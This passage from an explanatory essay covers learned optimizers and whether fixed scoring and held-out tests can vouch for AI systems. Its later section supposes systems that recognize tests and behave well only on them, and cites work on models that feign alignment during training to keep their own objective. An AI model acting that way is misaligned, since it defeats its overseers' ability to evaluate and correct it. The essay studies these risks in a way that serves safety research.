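Reading the code also helped the organizers explain why the original Schedule-Free AdamW was unstable on ResNet-50. The entry computed gradients with one set of weights and used an averaged set for the final model. ResNet-50 rescales its internal signals using statistics collected during training, and the entry had collected them with the wrong set. A corrected version trained stably but still missed the target.

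Staged trials on progressively larger tasks, like those that Lion's developers ran, limit the damage from such mistakes. If a harmful change gets through anyway, people need a way to undo it. Code changes are easy to undo, since a loop like autoresearch can restore the old file. A bad optimizer also changes the weights of the model it was training, so its users have to go back to a saved copy of the model as well as change the optimizer. VeLO's developers also relied on a saved version during meta-training.

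Approval can also go out of date. An unaltered recommendation model may get worse after release because people's interests change. Dong and colleagues call adapting to such changes a major challenge for deep learning, and they found research on automated maintenance less organized than research on other stages.

### Would these checks work on more capable systems?

The case for fixed scoring and outside tests is that researchers found bloat, overfitting and divergence by measuring these systems' output or running it on new tasks. A system that cannot alter the scoring or see the final tests in advance can pass only by being good or lucky, and adding tests makes a lucky pass less likely. If an optimizer fails on 5 per cent of tasks, the chance that 60 randomly chosen tasks reveal no failure is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent.

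The objection is that none of these systems could anticipate a check. The calculation assumes that the optimizer treats a test like any other task. If it could recognize tests and behave well only on them, it would pass 600 as easily as 60. AlgoPerf's ban on fingerprinting addresses a simple version of this problem, in which a person writes code to recognize the task and a jury can find that code. A capable system might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and the ability would be somewhere in its weights. Changing the tasks at the last moment would not help if the system could still tell that it was being tested.

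In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) raised the related concern that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one used in training. The two objectives could lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. A model that understood its situation might even behave as its developers wanted during training so that training would not change its own objective.

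Metz and colleagues acknowledged this suggestion in 2020. Their own optimizer was a much simpler case, and their results give no evidence that it had plans. Its bias toward small weights supports the milder claim that training can produce unintended tendencies, but a simple test was enough to reveal that bias.

The record supports fixed scoring and outside tests for systems that cannot tell when they are being tested, but it provides little evidence about systems that can. Self-editing coding agents are closer to being able to detect tests than any optimizer described here, because their language models can read test code and reason about what it checks. Inspection could help because it does not depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use, but the most detailed inspections of learned optimizers so far have covered small networks trained on simple problems.
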